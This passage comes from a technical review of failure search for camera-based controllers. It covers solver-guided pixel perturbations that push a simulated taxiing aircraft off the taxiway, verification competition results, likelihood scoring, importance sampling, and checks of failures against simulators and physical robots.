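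| Search | Choices per step | Limit on each pixel | Steps to failure | Average change used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | none found | |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | none found | |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 |
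| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 |
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.032 |

With two choices, the smallest limit that produced a failure was 0.028, or about 7 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. At 0.020, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. At 0.040, pushing left every time was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway after 11 seconds.

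At 0.035, a constant push to the left was too weak to cause a failure, but the search still found one. It first turned the aircraft to the right, then pushed left, and the aircraft swung across the centreline and off the left side. A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a steady push would eventually hold the aircraft 7 metres left of the centreline, but the aircraft first swings 30% too far, to 9.1 metres. This is still within the 10-metre limit. If the search first holds the aircraft 7 metres to the right and then reverses the push, the aircraft has to move 14 metres to reach the same point. Swinging 30% too far now adds 4.2 metres, which takes the aircraft 11.2 metres to the left, beyond the limit.

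With six choices, tree search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway after 46 seconds. An aircraft moving straight ahead would have passed the 200-metre mark after 40 seconds and ended the run. If the swinging aircraft kept the same speed, it must have travelled at an average of 25 to 30 degrees to the centreline. The camera's view at such angles is unusual for taxiing, so the network may have made larger errors than the disturbances alone would have caused.

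Tree search did worse with more disturbances to choose from. Every list with a limit of 0.035 includes the two full-strength pushes, so the 21-step failure was always available. With three, four and six choices, tree search still returned failures of 35 to 46 steps. These had lower log-likelihoods than the 21-step failure, so they were not the most likely failures available. Julian and colleagues explain that the search spent much of its effort on weak disturbances that rarely lead to failure.

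With six choices, deep Q-learning found a much shorter failure than tree search did, but with two choices it found a longer one. The study doesn't give the starting positions for the deep Q-learning runs, so part of the difference may come from where the aircraft started. Deep Q-learning took much longer to run, but its policy could steer the aircraft off the taxiway from many starting positions.

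### A comparison with random patterns

To find out whether the solver was necessary, the researchers replaced it with a random search that chose the most harmful of 5,000 random patterns at each step. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. If each pixel can change the command by one unit, the best of 5,000 random patterns changes it by about 42 units, a third of the 128 the solver can achieve. Random patterns with a limit of 0.035 would then be about as strong as the solver's patterns with a limit of 0.012. Even at 0.020, the solver's patterns did not push the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline.

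Julian and colleagues conclude that tools like Marabou are important for problems with many inputs, but their comparison shows only that a good method of choosing pixels is much better than guessing. A gradient-based attack would have been a harder test, because the network is so small and the changes so slight that the attack might have produced patterns almost as harmful as Marabou's in far less time. The abstract claims that AST finds failures with more likely disturbances than baseline methods do, but the random baseline found no failures to compare.

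### Faded edge lines and gaps in the centreline

The researchers then examined the images from the 21-step failure. The disturbed images are hard to interpret because they have only 128 pixels, so the researchers reconstructed full-size views that would produce the same pixel values when shrunk. Many views would fit, and they chose to create theirs by brightening or darkening pixels in the original camera image, which keeps the scene recognizable.

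In these views, the lines along the taxiway's edges are so dark that they are hard to see. This suggests that the network relies on the edge lines to estimate the aircraft's position. It also helps explain why such small changes were enough. Darkening the lines by at most 0.035 almost hides them, so they can't have been much more than a few hundredths brighter than their surroundings in the small image.

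The other clue was that the solver could change the rudder command much more at 14 and 15 seconds, when the aircraft was crossing the centreline in a gap between two dashes, than at earlier steps. With no paint directly ahead, the network may have had to rely more on the edge lines.

To check this explanation, the researchers ran the same policy from different starting points along the taxiway, so that the aircraft crossed the centreline at a dash in some runs and in a gap in others. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed in a gap and stayed on the taxiway when it crossed at a dash. This is good evidence that the gaps contributed to the failure, because the network and the policy were the same in every run. It doesn't show that crossing at a dash is safe, because the search had optimized the policy for the original starting point, and a new search from each starting point might have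 found other failures.

The evidence about the edge lines is weaker because the researchers didn't run a separate experiment on them. They could have removed the lines from the simulated taxiway, much as Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking that misled their network.

A solver can also identify the pixels that matter. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through an image one pixel at a time and keeps a list of irrelevant pixels. For each new pixel, the solver checks whether the output could change by more than a set amount if this pixel and all those on the list varied within a limit. If it could not, the pixel joins the list. Otherwise, the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the solver supplies an altered image that shows its effect. At the end, no permitted change to the irrelevant pixels can change the output by more than the set amount. The paper's tests included an aircraft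 taxiing network. The order in which the method visits the pixels affects the result, so a tester who wanted to confirm the role of the edge lines should try several orders.

### What the method needs from the controller

AST usually treats the whole simulation as a black box, and X-Plane remained one here. But Marabou needs the network's structure and every weight, so a tester who receives a controller as a compiled program can't use this method.

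The method also depends on the network having a single output. If a network controls both steering and braking, the image change that turns the vehicle most is probably not the one that delays braking most. At each step, the search then has to choose how to mix the two changes as well as how large the combined change should be. A network that plans a path of ten points has 20 outputs, and the search may have to choose almost as many numbers as it would with a coarse image. The tester could reduce that number by selecting one quantity to alter, such as the sideways position of the last point, but the search would then miss failures that require a different combination.

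If the controller has memory, the pattern that changes the current command most may have little effect on later commands, while a weaker pattern might leave a lasting error in the stored information. The search would never try the weaker pattern, because the solver considers only the current command.

Julian and colleagues suggest several extensions. The search could choose δ from a continuous range, and the disturbances could be skid marks or puddles, since a camera might never record the patterns the solver finds. Adding a second camera on the left wing might make the controller more robust. They ran the whole study in one simulator, X-Plane, and suggest using a real aircraft to check how accurate it is.

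### How well solvers handle larger networks

A yearly competition measures how well verification tools handle larger networks. Eleven teams entered in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight had entered the previous edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Marabou came second in 2023 but was not entered in 2026. The leading tools now run on graphics processors and calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output for a whole set of inputs at once. When these limits are too loose to settle the problem, the tools split it into cases.

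For each problem in the competition, tools must determine whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but many of those involve small networks. The table shows its results on some of the problems with images.

| Problem set | Values per image | Network parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
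|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These networks are thousands of times larger than the taxiing network, but the difficulty of a problem also depends on how much of the image can change. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. In the problems with a moving camera, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Nine tools solved all 60 problems based on a taxiing controller joined to an image generator. This combined network, which *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced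 for proofs, has about 200,000 parameters but only four inputs.

Another set of 60 problems uses networks trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them. The set was built to be hard, and on 36 of the problems the same tool had earlier needed more than 100 seconds or failed to finish within 1,000. The size of the change also matters. On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the networks trained for changes of up to 2 grey levels out of 255 classify about 84% of unaltered images correctly. Those trained for 8 levels, close to the 7 that steered the aircraft off the taxiway, classify only 57% correctly.

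The competition's time limits are also far too long for AST. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, each tool has 100 seconds per query. If a 40-step run needs two rounds of queries per step and each round takes 100 seconds, the run takes more than two hours, even with enough graphics processors to run all the queries in a round at once. A tree search with thousands of runs would be impractical unless most queries finished much sooner.

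Solvers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from one tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the next best tool solved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so the organizers had no direct evidence against ACT's extra proofs. Solver errors matter less for failure search than for proofs. If a solver returns a harmful image, the tester can run the network on it and check. If the solver wrongly reports that no such image exists, the search uses a weaker disturbance and may miss a failure.

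Failure search can also work without the guarantee. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the competition, looks for counterexamples only with a gradient-based attack. It found all 11 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found among the networks trained for robustness, all 33 for CIFAR-100, and 35 for TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN found 38. These results may overstate the attack's strength, because the designers of the last two sets seem to have known in advance which problems had counterexamples. Even so, for a network too large to run a solver on at every step, a tester could use gradients throughout the search and run the solver on a few of the images to estimate how much stronger the disturbances could have been.

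## Judging how likely a found failure is

AST assigns a log-likelihood to each failure it finds, and testers call the failure with the highest value the most likely. In the taxiing study, that ranking depends on the unit the tester uses to measure pixel changes. The log-likelihood also doesn't measure how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway. Estimating that frequency requires a better disturbance model and a different kind of calculation.

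### Reconstructing the published log-likelihoods

Julian and colleagues score each disturbance by the height of a normal curve at δ, the largest change to any pixel. They don't state the curve's standard deviation, but their results reveal it. The published totals match a standard normal curve, with a standard deviation of 1, evaluated at δ/0.01. Each step then contributes

−0.919 − (δ/0.01)² / 2.

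At δ = 0.028 this is −4.84, so 26 such steps total −125.8. Eleven steps at δ = 0.040 total −98.1. Both totals match the published values.

The formula printed in the study differs slightly because it uses δ directly, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A standard deviation of 0.01 then makes the curve 100 times as tall, which adds log 100, or 4.605, to every step. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the study's results for tree search.

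| Failure found | Published log-likelihood | In raw pixel units | Relative to no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 choices, 26 steps at 0.028 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −101.9 |
| 2 choices, 24 steps at 0.029 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −100.9 |
| 2 choices, 21 steps at 0.035 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −128.6 |
| 2 choices, 11 steps at 0.040 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −88.0 |
| 3 choices, 35 steps, up to 0.035 | −215.9 | −54.7 | −183.8 |
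| 4 choices, 35 steps, up to 0.035 | −213.9 | −52.7 | −181.7 |
| 6 choices, 46 steps, up to 0.035 | −249.5 | −37.7 | −207.3 |

The 11-step failure is the most likely of the seven according to the published figures. In raw pixel units, the 26-step failure is the most likely and the 11-step failure ranks fourth.

### Densities and units

The order changes because the height of the curve is a density, or probability per unit of δ. The chance that δ falls between 0.0275 and 0.0285 is about 0.0008 in either unit. This is a height of 0.0079 times a width of 0.1 in standard deviations, or 0.79 times 0.001 in pixel units. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses the general rule that changing the variable multiplies the density by a factor but leaves total probabilities the same.

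The factor would cancel if every run had the same number of steps, but runs stop when the aircraft fails. The factor therefore counts 26 times for the 26-step failure and only 11 times for the 11-step failure.

This could also mislead the search. In raw pixel units, a step with no disturbance earns a reward of +3.7, and every disturbance smaller than about 0.027 earns a positive reward. The learner would gain reward by delaying the failure with weak disturbances.

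One fix is to compare all runs over the same number of steps, say 50, and count the steps after a failure as undisturbed. Another is to subtract the log density of an undisturbed step from that of each step, as in the last column of the table. Both give the same ranking in any unit. The 11-step failure has a log density 13.9 higher than the 26-step one, so its density is about a million times higher.

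A tester can also use probabilities instead of densities. In their small lidar experiment, Delecki and colleagues removed each laser point on a vehicle with probability 0.1. The probability of removing a particular set of n points out of m is therefore 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ, which has no unit. Runs of different lengths can then be compared directly, because the probability of a run that stops early includes everything that could have happened afterwards.

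### Better failures that the search missed

When a search chooses between only two pushes of equal size, every step lowers the score by the same amount, so the most likely failure is the fastest one. With a limit of 0.035, the fastest one found took 21 steps and scored −147.9. With three, four and six choices, tree search did not find it and returned failures that scored −215.9, −213.9 and −249.5.

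These three longer failures all needed more full-strength pushes than the 21-step failure, plus some weaker pushes or undisturbed steps. Based on the published totals, the three-choice failure used 30 full-strength pushes, the four-choice failure used 29, and the six-choice failure used between 30 and 32.

The comparison depends on the score. In raw pixel units, the six-choice failure would score better than the 21-step failure (−37.7 versus −51.2). On the published score and relative to no disturbance, the 21-step failure is clearly better than all three.

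An easy precaution against such misses is to collect the failures from every search, score them with the same disturbance model, and replay the best-scoring ones from the same starting state.

### One number for 128 pixels

A disturbance of 0.035 carries a likelihood penalty of 6.1 relative to no disturbance, whether it changes one pixel or all 128, and whether its pattern is random or designed by a solver.

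This penalty is far too low if the disturbances represent camera noise. Suppose each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the solver changes all 128 pixels by the full 0.035. The penalty for each image is then 128 times as large, or 784. The total for the 21-step failure is about 16,500, compared with 128.6 under the study's model, so ordinary noise would effectively never produce this failure.

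But the disturbances may resemble something more common than noise, such as worn paint. Wear could darken the taxiway's edge lines much as this failure did, and it would change many pixels together, in the same direction, along the whole taxiway. At an airport with badly worn lines, an image sequence like this might be quite common.

The published log-likelihood is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how likely such a failure is in practice. To estimate that likelihood, a tester has to identify a physical cause and find out how often it occurs.

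### Disturbances that persist

The taxiing study, like Lee and colleagues, treats time steps as independent, which makes lasting disturbances such as glare, dirt and skid marks look far too rare. A better model gives each disturbance a probability that depends on the one before:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × p(x₃ given x₂) × …

For example, suppose each disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus some fresh noise, with the overall standard deviation still 0.01. A constant push then becomes much more likely, because only its first step is unlikely. The 11-step failure pushes left at 0.040 throughout, and its negative log-likelihood relative to no disturbance falls from 88.0 to 12.2.

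The 21-step failure pushes one way and then the other. If it changes direction once, its penalty stays at 128.6, because the reversal alone adds 116 and cancels the reduction from the steady stretches. Under this model, the gap between the two failures widens from 41 to 116. The value of 0.9 is illustrative, but it shows that a search with realistic persistence may return a different kind of failure.

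### Fitting a disturbance model to recorded images

A tester can estimate how often a network makes each kind of error by running it on recorded images with known positions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did this for TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. Using 11,108 images, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues divided positions into five ranges and headings into three, then counted how often each true value led to each estimate.

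In 7,035 of the images, the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead. The network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Păsăreanu and colleagues used this table to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway, but it could also serve as a disturbance model for AST. At each step, the search would choose an estimate from the table, and the reward would be the logarithm of that estimate's probability.

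This solves the problem with units, and it weights harmful images by how often they appear in the recordings. However, the search would find the errors that take the aircraft off the taxiway, but not the images that cause them.

The table gives a probability of zero to any error that never occurred in the recordings, so a search could never choose it. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway produced an estimate on the right. Assigning a small positive probability to unobserved errors keeps them available to the search. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the chance of failure, but the intervals left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation couldn't get beyond four time steps in two hours.

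Their table assumes that the images are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Images from one drive share the same light and weather, so 11,108 images from ten drives would contain only about ten independent samples of the weather.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such a table can hide differences in accuracy between lighting conditions. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest chance of a large deviation over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

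| Lighting | Chance of a large deviation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Bright, then dark halfway | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright halfway | 0.368 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row assumes that the light changes at random at every step. Its value is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the value for a dark one, but it is fairly close to the overall average. The network's accuracy on all the images implies that about 57% of them were dark, and choosing the light once per run in that proportion would give an average of roughly 0.33.

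The effect is much larger for a particular sequence of errors, which is what AST scores. Watson and colleagues print part of their counts for an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The network wrongly reports a left turn in 44 of 1,056 bright images and 621 of 1,147 dark ones. At the combined error rate of 30%, ten such errors in a row would have a probability of about 6 in a million. If the light stays the same for the whole run, the probability is about 1 in 900, roughly 180 times higher. Even that figure treats the images within each kind of light as independent.

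Researchers have modelled persistence in other ways too. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, describe missed detections with a Markov chain that switches between detecting an object and missing it, so a missed object can stay missed for a while. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, fitted models of human drivers to recorded highway traffic. They drew a driving style for the surrounding cars at the start of each run and kept it until the end.

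For a camera-based controller, a tester could build a disturbance model in four steps:

1. Record many separate drives, with accurate positions and notes on the light, weather and state of the markings.
2. Group the images by vehicle position and condition, and count the errors in each group.
3. Measure how long each condition and each error lasts, and include that in the model.
4. Simulate runs from the model and compare them with drives left out of the fitting. The lengths of the runs of consecutive errors should match, as well as the overall error rate.

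### From a search to a failure probability

Even with a perfect disturbance model, the most likely failure can account for only a small part of the risk. In the three-step example used earlier, "mild, strong" contributes 0.0009 of the total failure probability of 0.00208. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, compare a driving system's behaviour to a landscape where low ground is dangerous. Finding one failure identifies a single low point, but estimating risk requires measuring the whole area below the safe level.

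Random sampling can estimate that area, but measuring a small probability p with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(p × ε²) runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a probability of 0.001, which takes 10 million runs to measure with a relative error of 1%.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs. The tester draws disturbances from a proposal, a distribution q that produces more failures than the real one, p, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

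estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failing runs,

where N is the number of runs and x is the sequence of disturbances in a run. If the proposal makes a sequence ten times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts one tenth as much. Any fixed change of units multiplies p(x) and q(x) by the same factor and cancels out.

In the three-step example, a tester could use this proposal at every step:

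| Disturbance | Real probability | Probability in the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |
| mild | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| strong | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps, so a "mild, strong" run counts as 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of a failure. In 1,000 runs, this proposal produces about 109 failures and estimates the true failure probability, 0.00208, with a standard error of about 0.0002. With 1,000 ordinary random runs, the standard error is 0.0014, because they produce only about two failures on average and have a one-in-eight chance of producing none.

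The ideal proposal samples only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact value. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure probability. They approximated the proposal with the cross-entropy method.

AST outputs a single sequence, or a policy that keeps producing similar ones, so its output is not a proposal. But the same kind of learner can be trained to produce proposals. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to do this, and combines several proposals so that they cover different kinds of failure.

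### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose a tester builds a proposal around the failure "mild, strong". The first disturbance is now mild with probability 0.899, strong with probability 0.1 and absent with probability 0.001. Later steps use the same proposal as before.

Failures that begin with an undisturbed step have a combined probability of 0.0009, or 43% of the total. With this proposal, 1,000 runs have about a 5% chance of containing such a failure. In the other 95% of cases, the estimate is near 0.0012, with an apparent standard error of 0.0001. That estimate is far too low, although it looks twice as precise as the one from the better proposal.

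When one of the missing failures does appear, its weight is usually 18, which raises the estimate to about 0.019, nine times the true value. The estimates still average out to the true value over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the method once will probably get an underestimate that looks reliable. If the proposal gives those failures zero probability, even repetition can't correct the error.

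One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution. This caps every weight at 10, which limits how much a single run can distort the estimate. But those 100 runs still have only about a 9% chance of reaching the missing region.

The weights are harder to control in long runs, because each run's weight is the product of its per-step weights. A weight of 1.5 per step grows to about 11 million over 40 steps, and a few runs can then dominate the result.

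### Failure rates for two vision-based driving systems

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a highway driving network that receives a camera image and lidar measurements. It drove in a simulated section of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars. They measured danger by the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept moving as they were. The estimates below give the number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors. (The table in the paper labels them as results for a controller without a camera, but the text makes clear that they belong to this one.)

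| Time to collision below | Importance sampling, 50,000 runs | Random sampling, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling, and the standard errors are smaller in three of the four rows. But the importance sampling estimate is lower than the random sampling estimate in every row, by about 2.5 standard errors at 0.24 seconds. A proposal that missed some of the dangerous situations would produce this pattern. The pattern could also be due to chance, especially since the four rows come from the same runs. O'Kelly and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

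Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a commercial camera-based driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. They varied the weather and the starting positions and behaviour of five other cars on a highway. CARLA rendered the camera images from these conditions, so rain or low sun affected the whole image and lasted for the whole run.

Norden and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which reaches rare failures in stages. The method starts with ordinary random runs, discards the safest ones and replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones. The alterations keep the runs in proportion to their real probabilities. The method repeats this until enough runs fail, then multiplies the fractions that passed each stage to estimate the failure probability. If a tenth of the runs pass each of four stages, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative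 model on the dangerous runs and used it as the proposal for importance sampling.

A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes extremely close calls as well as crashes. About 1 in 10,000 runs failed. Each run lasted up to ten seconds at roughly 20 metres per second, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. For events with a time to collision of up to one second, importance sampling had about a hundredth of the variance of random sampling, even when random sampling got extra runs to match the computation used to build the proposal distribution. But for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, random sampling was more efficient than multilevel splitting alone.

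The reference value came from about 160,000 random runs. At the reported rate, these would contain only about 16 failures, which gives a standard error of around 25%.

Many of the failures involved direct sunlight or heavy rain, and the typical rain failure was twice as likely under the paper's model as the typical sunlight failure. A search over small pixel changes would not have given either likelihood.

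The estimate of one failure in 1,250 miles doesn't apply to OpenPilot on real roads, because most cars that use it also have radar, which CARLA couldn't simulate, and the test left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that multilevel splitting can miss some kinds of failure if it uses too few runs or if the altered copies don't move easily from one kind to another.

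They warn that the estimate is biased if the model of traffic and weather is wrong, and that no search algorithm can correct for this. Sinha and colleagues mention calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible models as one way to deal with the uncertainty. For example, if heavy rain could occur during 1% to 5% of driving time, a tester can report the failure rate at both ends of that range.

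## Confirming, diagnosing and repairing a failure

A search reports a failure after a single simulated run. The failure may be a fluke of the simulator, or it may occur only on simulated images. Retraining the controller to fix either kind of failure wastes effort and can introduce new failures.

### Replaying the failure

The tester first reruns the same disturbances from the same starting state. A deterministic simulator would give the same result every time, but many driving simulators are not deterministic. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed.

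*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between repeated tests in CARLA with the same initial conditions and events. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a study of CARLA found that a third of its driving scenarios were potentially flaky, because of factors such as simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported a much lower rate, 1% to 5% of test cases, depending on the definition of failure. Since the rate varies so much between studies, testers need to measure it for their own simulator.

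Fixing the random seed doesn't remove all of this variation. One of the two systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) is a small rover whose programs run at the same time and exchange messages. A message can arrive just before a control step in one run and just after it in the next.

Failures found by AST are especially sensitive to such variation. The reward is highest for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure, so the vehicle often ends barely past the limit. In the three-step example, "mild, strong" takes the aircraft to exactly 5 metres. If variation in the simulator shifts the final position by a few centimetres in either direction, about half of the replays will end safely.

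A search also picks out flukes. If it tries 5,000 sequences that normally end safely, and each has a 1% chance of failing because of simulator variation, it will report about 50 false failures. The original run therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the failure is repeatable. If ten replays all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure occurs in at least 74% of runs. If none fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

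The study that measured a rate of 1% to 5% discarded its flaky tests. Discarding them is reasonable when building a dataset, but in validation it can hide a real problem, because real vehicles don't behave identically every time either. A tester can keep the failure and record how often it occurs. If three replays in ten fail, the tester adds log 0.3, or −1.2, to the log-likelihood. This makes sense only if the variation resembles the real vehicle's. If it comes from a simulator bug, the tester should fix the bug.

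A second simulator can also be used to check a failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds this check into the search by scoring each test separately in each simulator. If a failure occurs in both, a bug in one of them is unlikely to be the cause. But both simulators may leave out the same feature of real images, and a failure that occurs in only one may still be real.

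### The same tests on a physical car

Real cameras add noise, adjust their exposure and blur the image when the vehicle moves. Real scenes also have changing light and cluttered backgrounds that a renderer may leave out. A network can come to depend on details that appear only in real images or only in rendered ones.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same tests in simulation and on a small physical car on indoor tracks, with two controllers. One is an end-to-end camera network, which they trained on nearly 180,000 real images from the first of two rooms. The other uses a depth sensor to detect obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them.

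They also tried two combinations of real and simulated equipment. In one, the physical car drove while the controller received simulated sensor data for the car's current position. In the other, the controller received real sensor data with simulated objects, such as obstacles, added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Controller and course | Real car, real data | Full simulation | Real car, simulated data | Real car, mixed data |
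|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation agreed with the real car in three of the six rows. For the camera controller, it produced failures on the hard course that the real car never had, and it missed the failures in the second room. Mixed data gave the right number of failures in every row.

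The simulated images caused the false failures on the hard course. The failures continued when the physical car replaced the simulated one, and stopped when mostly real images replaced the simulated ones. The simulated motion was also inaccurate, but it didn't cause these failures. With the same steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's.

Both comparisons use few runs. On the hard course, a split of 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 would be very unlikely if the real and simulated failure rates were equal. The split of 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 in the second room is weaker evidence, because chance alone could produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

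This camera network was trained only on real images, so simulated images were unlike its training data. The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues was instead trained on simulated images, so it might fail on a real taxiway even without any disturbance.

Lambertenghi and colleagues think the failures in the second room did not appear in simulation because the simulator's visuals were static and did not show the change of surroundings. If so, no search algorithm could have found those failures in that simulator.

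Running every test both in simulation and on a track would be too expensive with a full-size car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to choose which tests to run on a track with a real autonomous vehicle. They report that simulation can effectively identify worthwhile track tests.

### Do failures in world models transfer?

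*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) says that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, but the study it cites did not test this.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The monitor uses a world model that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. The researchers trained the world model only on recordings of normal work, so its uncertainty should rise when something unusual happens. The monitor reports a failure if the highest smoothed uncertainty in a recording exceeds a threshold set from other normal recordings.

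Ward and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings of a real robot, seven of normal work and nine of failures, mostly dropped cables. Averaged over 32 ways of setting the threshold, the monitor detected 95.1% of the failures and correctly passed 87.9% of the normal recordings. The next best method detected 91.3% of the failures, but with only nine failures, that difference is about a third of one recording.

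The failures had already happened on the real robot while a technician was operating it remotely. Nobody found a failure in the world model first and then reproduced it on the robot. The study is evidence that a world model can help detect real failures as they develop, but it does not show whether failures generated by a world model would also happen in reality.

### Corrupting a live camera stream

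A tester can also run a real vehicle in real surroundings and corrupt its camera images before they reach the controller, so that only the disturbance is artificial.

Fang and colleagues, whose benchmark changes corruptions during a run, also did this with a physical robot arm. The controller is a neural network with 3 billion parameters that takes two camera images, the arm's joint positions and a written instruction. It had to place a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster. A human operator judged whether each attempt succeeded.

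| Condition | Cube placed | Cup placed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Motion blur added by software | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Darkness and noise added by software | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Dimmed room, with noise added by software | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The two conditions in the last two rows were not equally severe, so the results don't show that artificial darkness is a poor substitute for real darkness. Under normal lighting, the main camera's images had an average brightness of about 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The software's settings would reduce this to about 36, while in the dimmed room it was 15 to 19. The added noise was similar, with a standard deviation of about 13 levels. The image in the dimmed room was therefore about half as bright for the same amount of added noise, not counting the camera's own noise. A fair comparison would match both brightness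 and noise.

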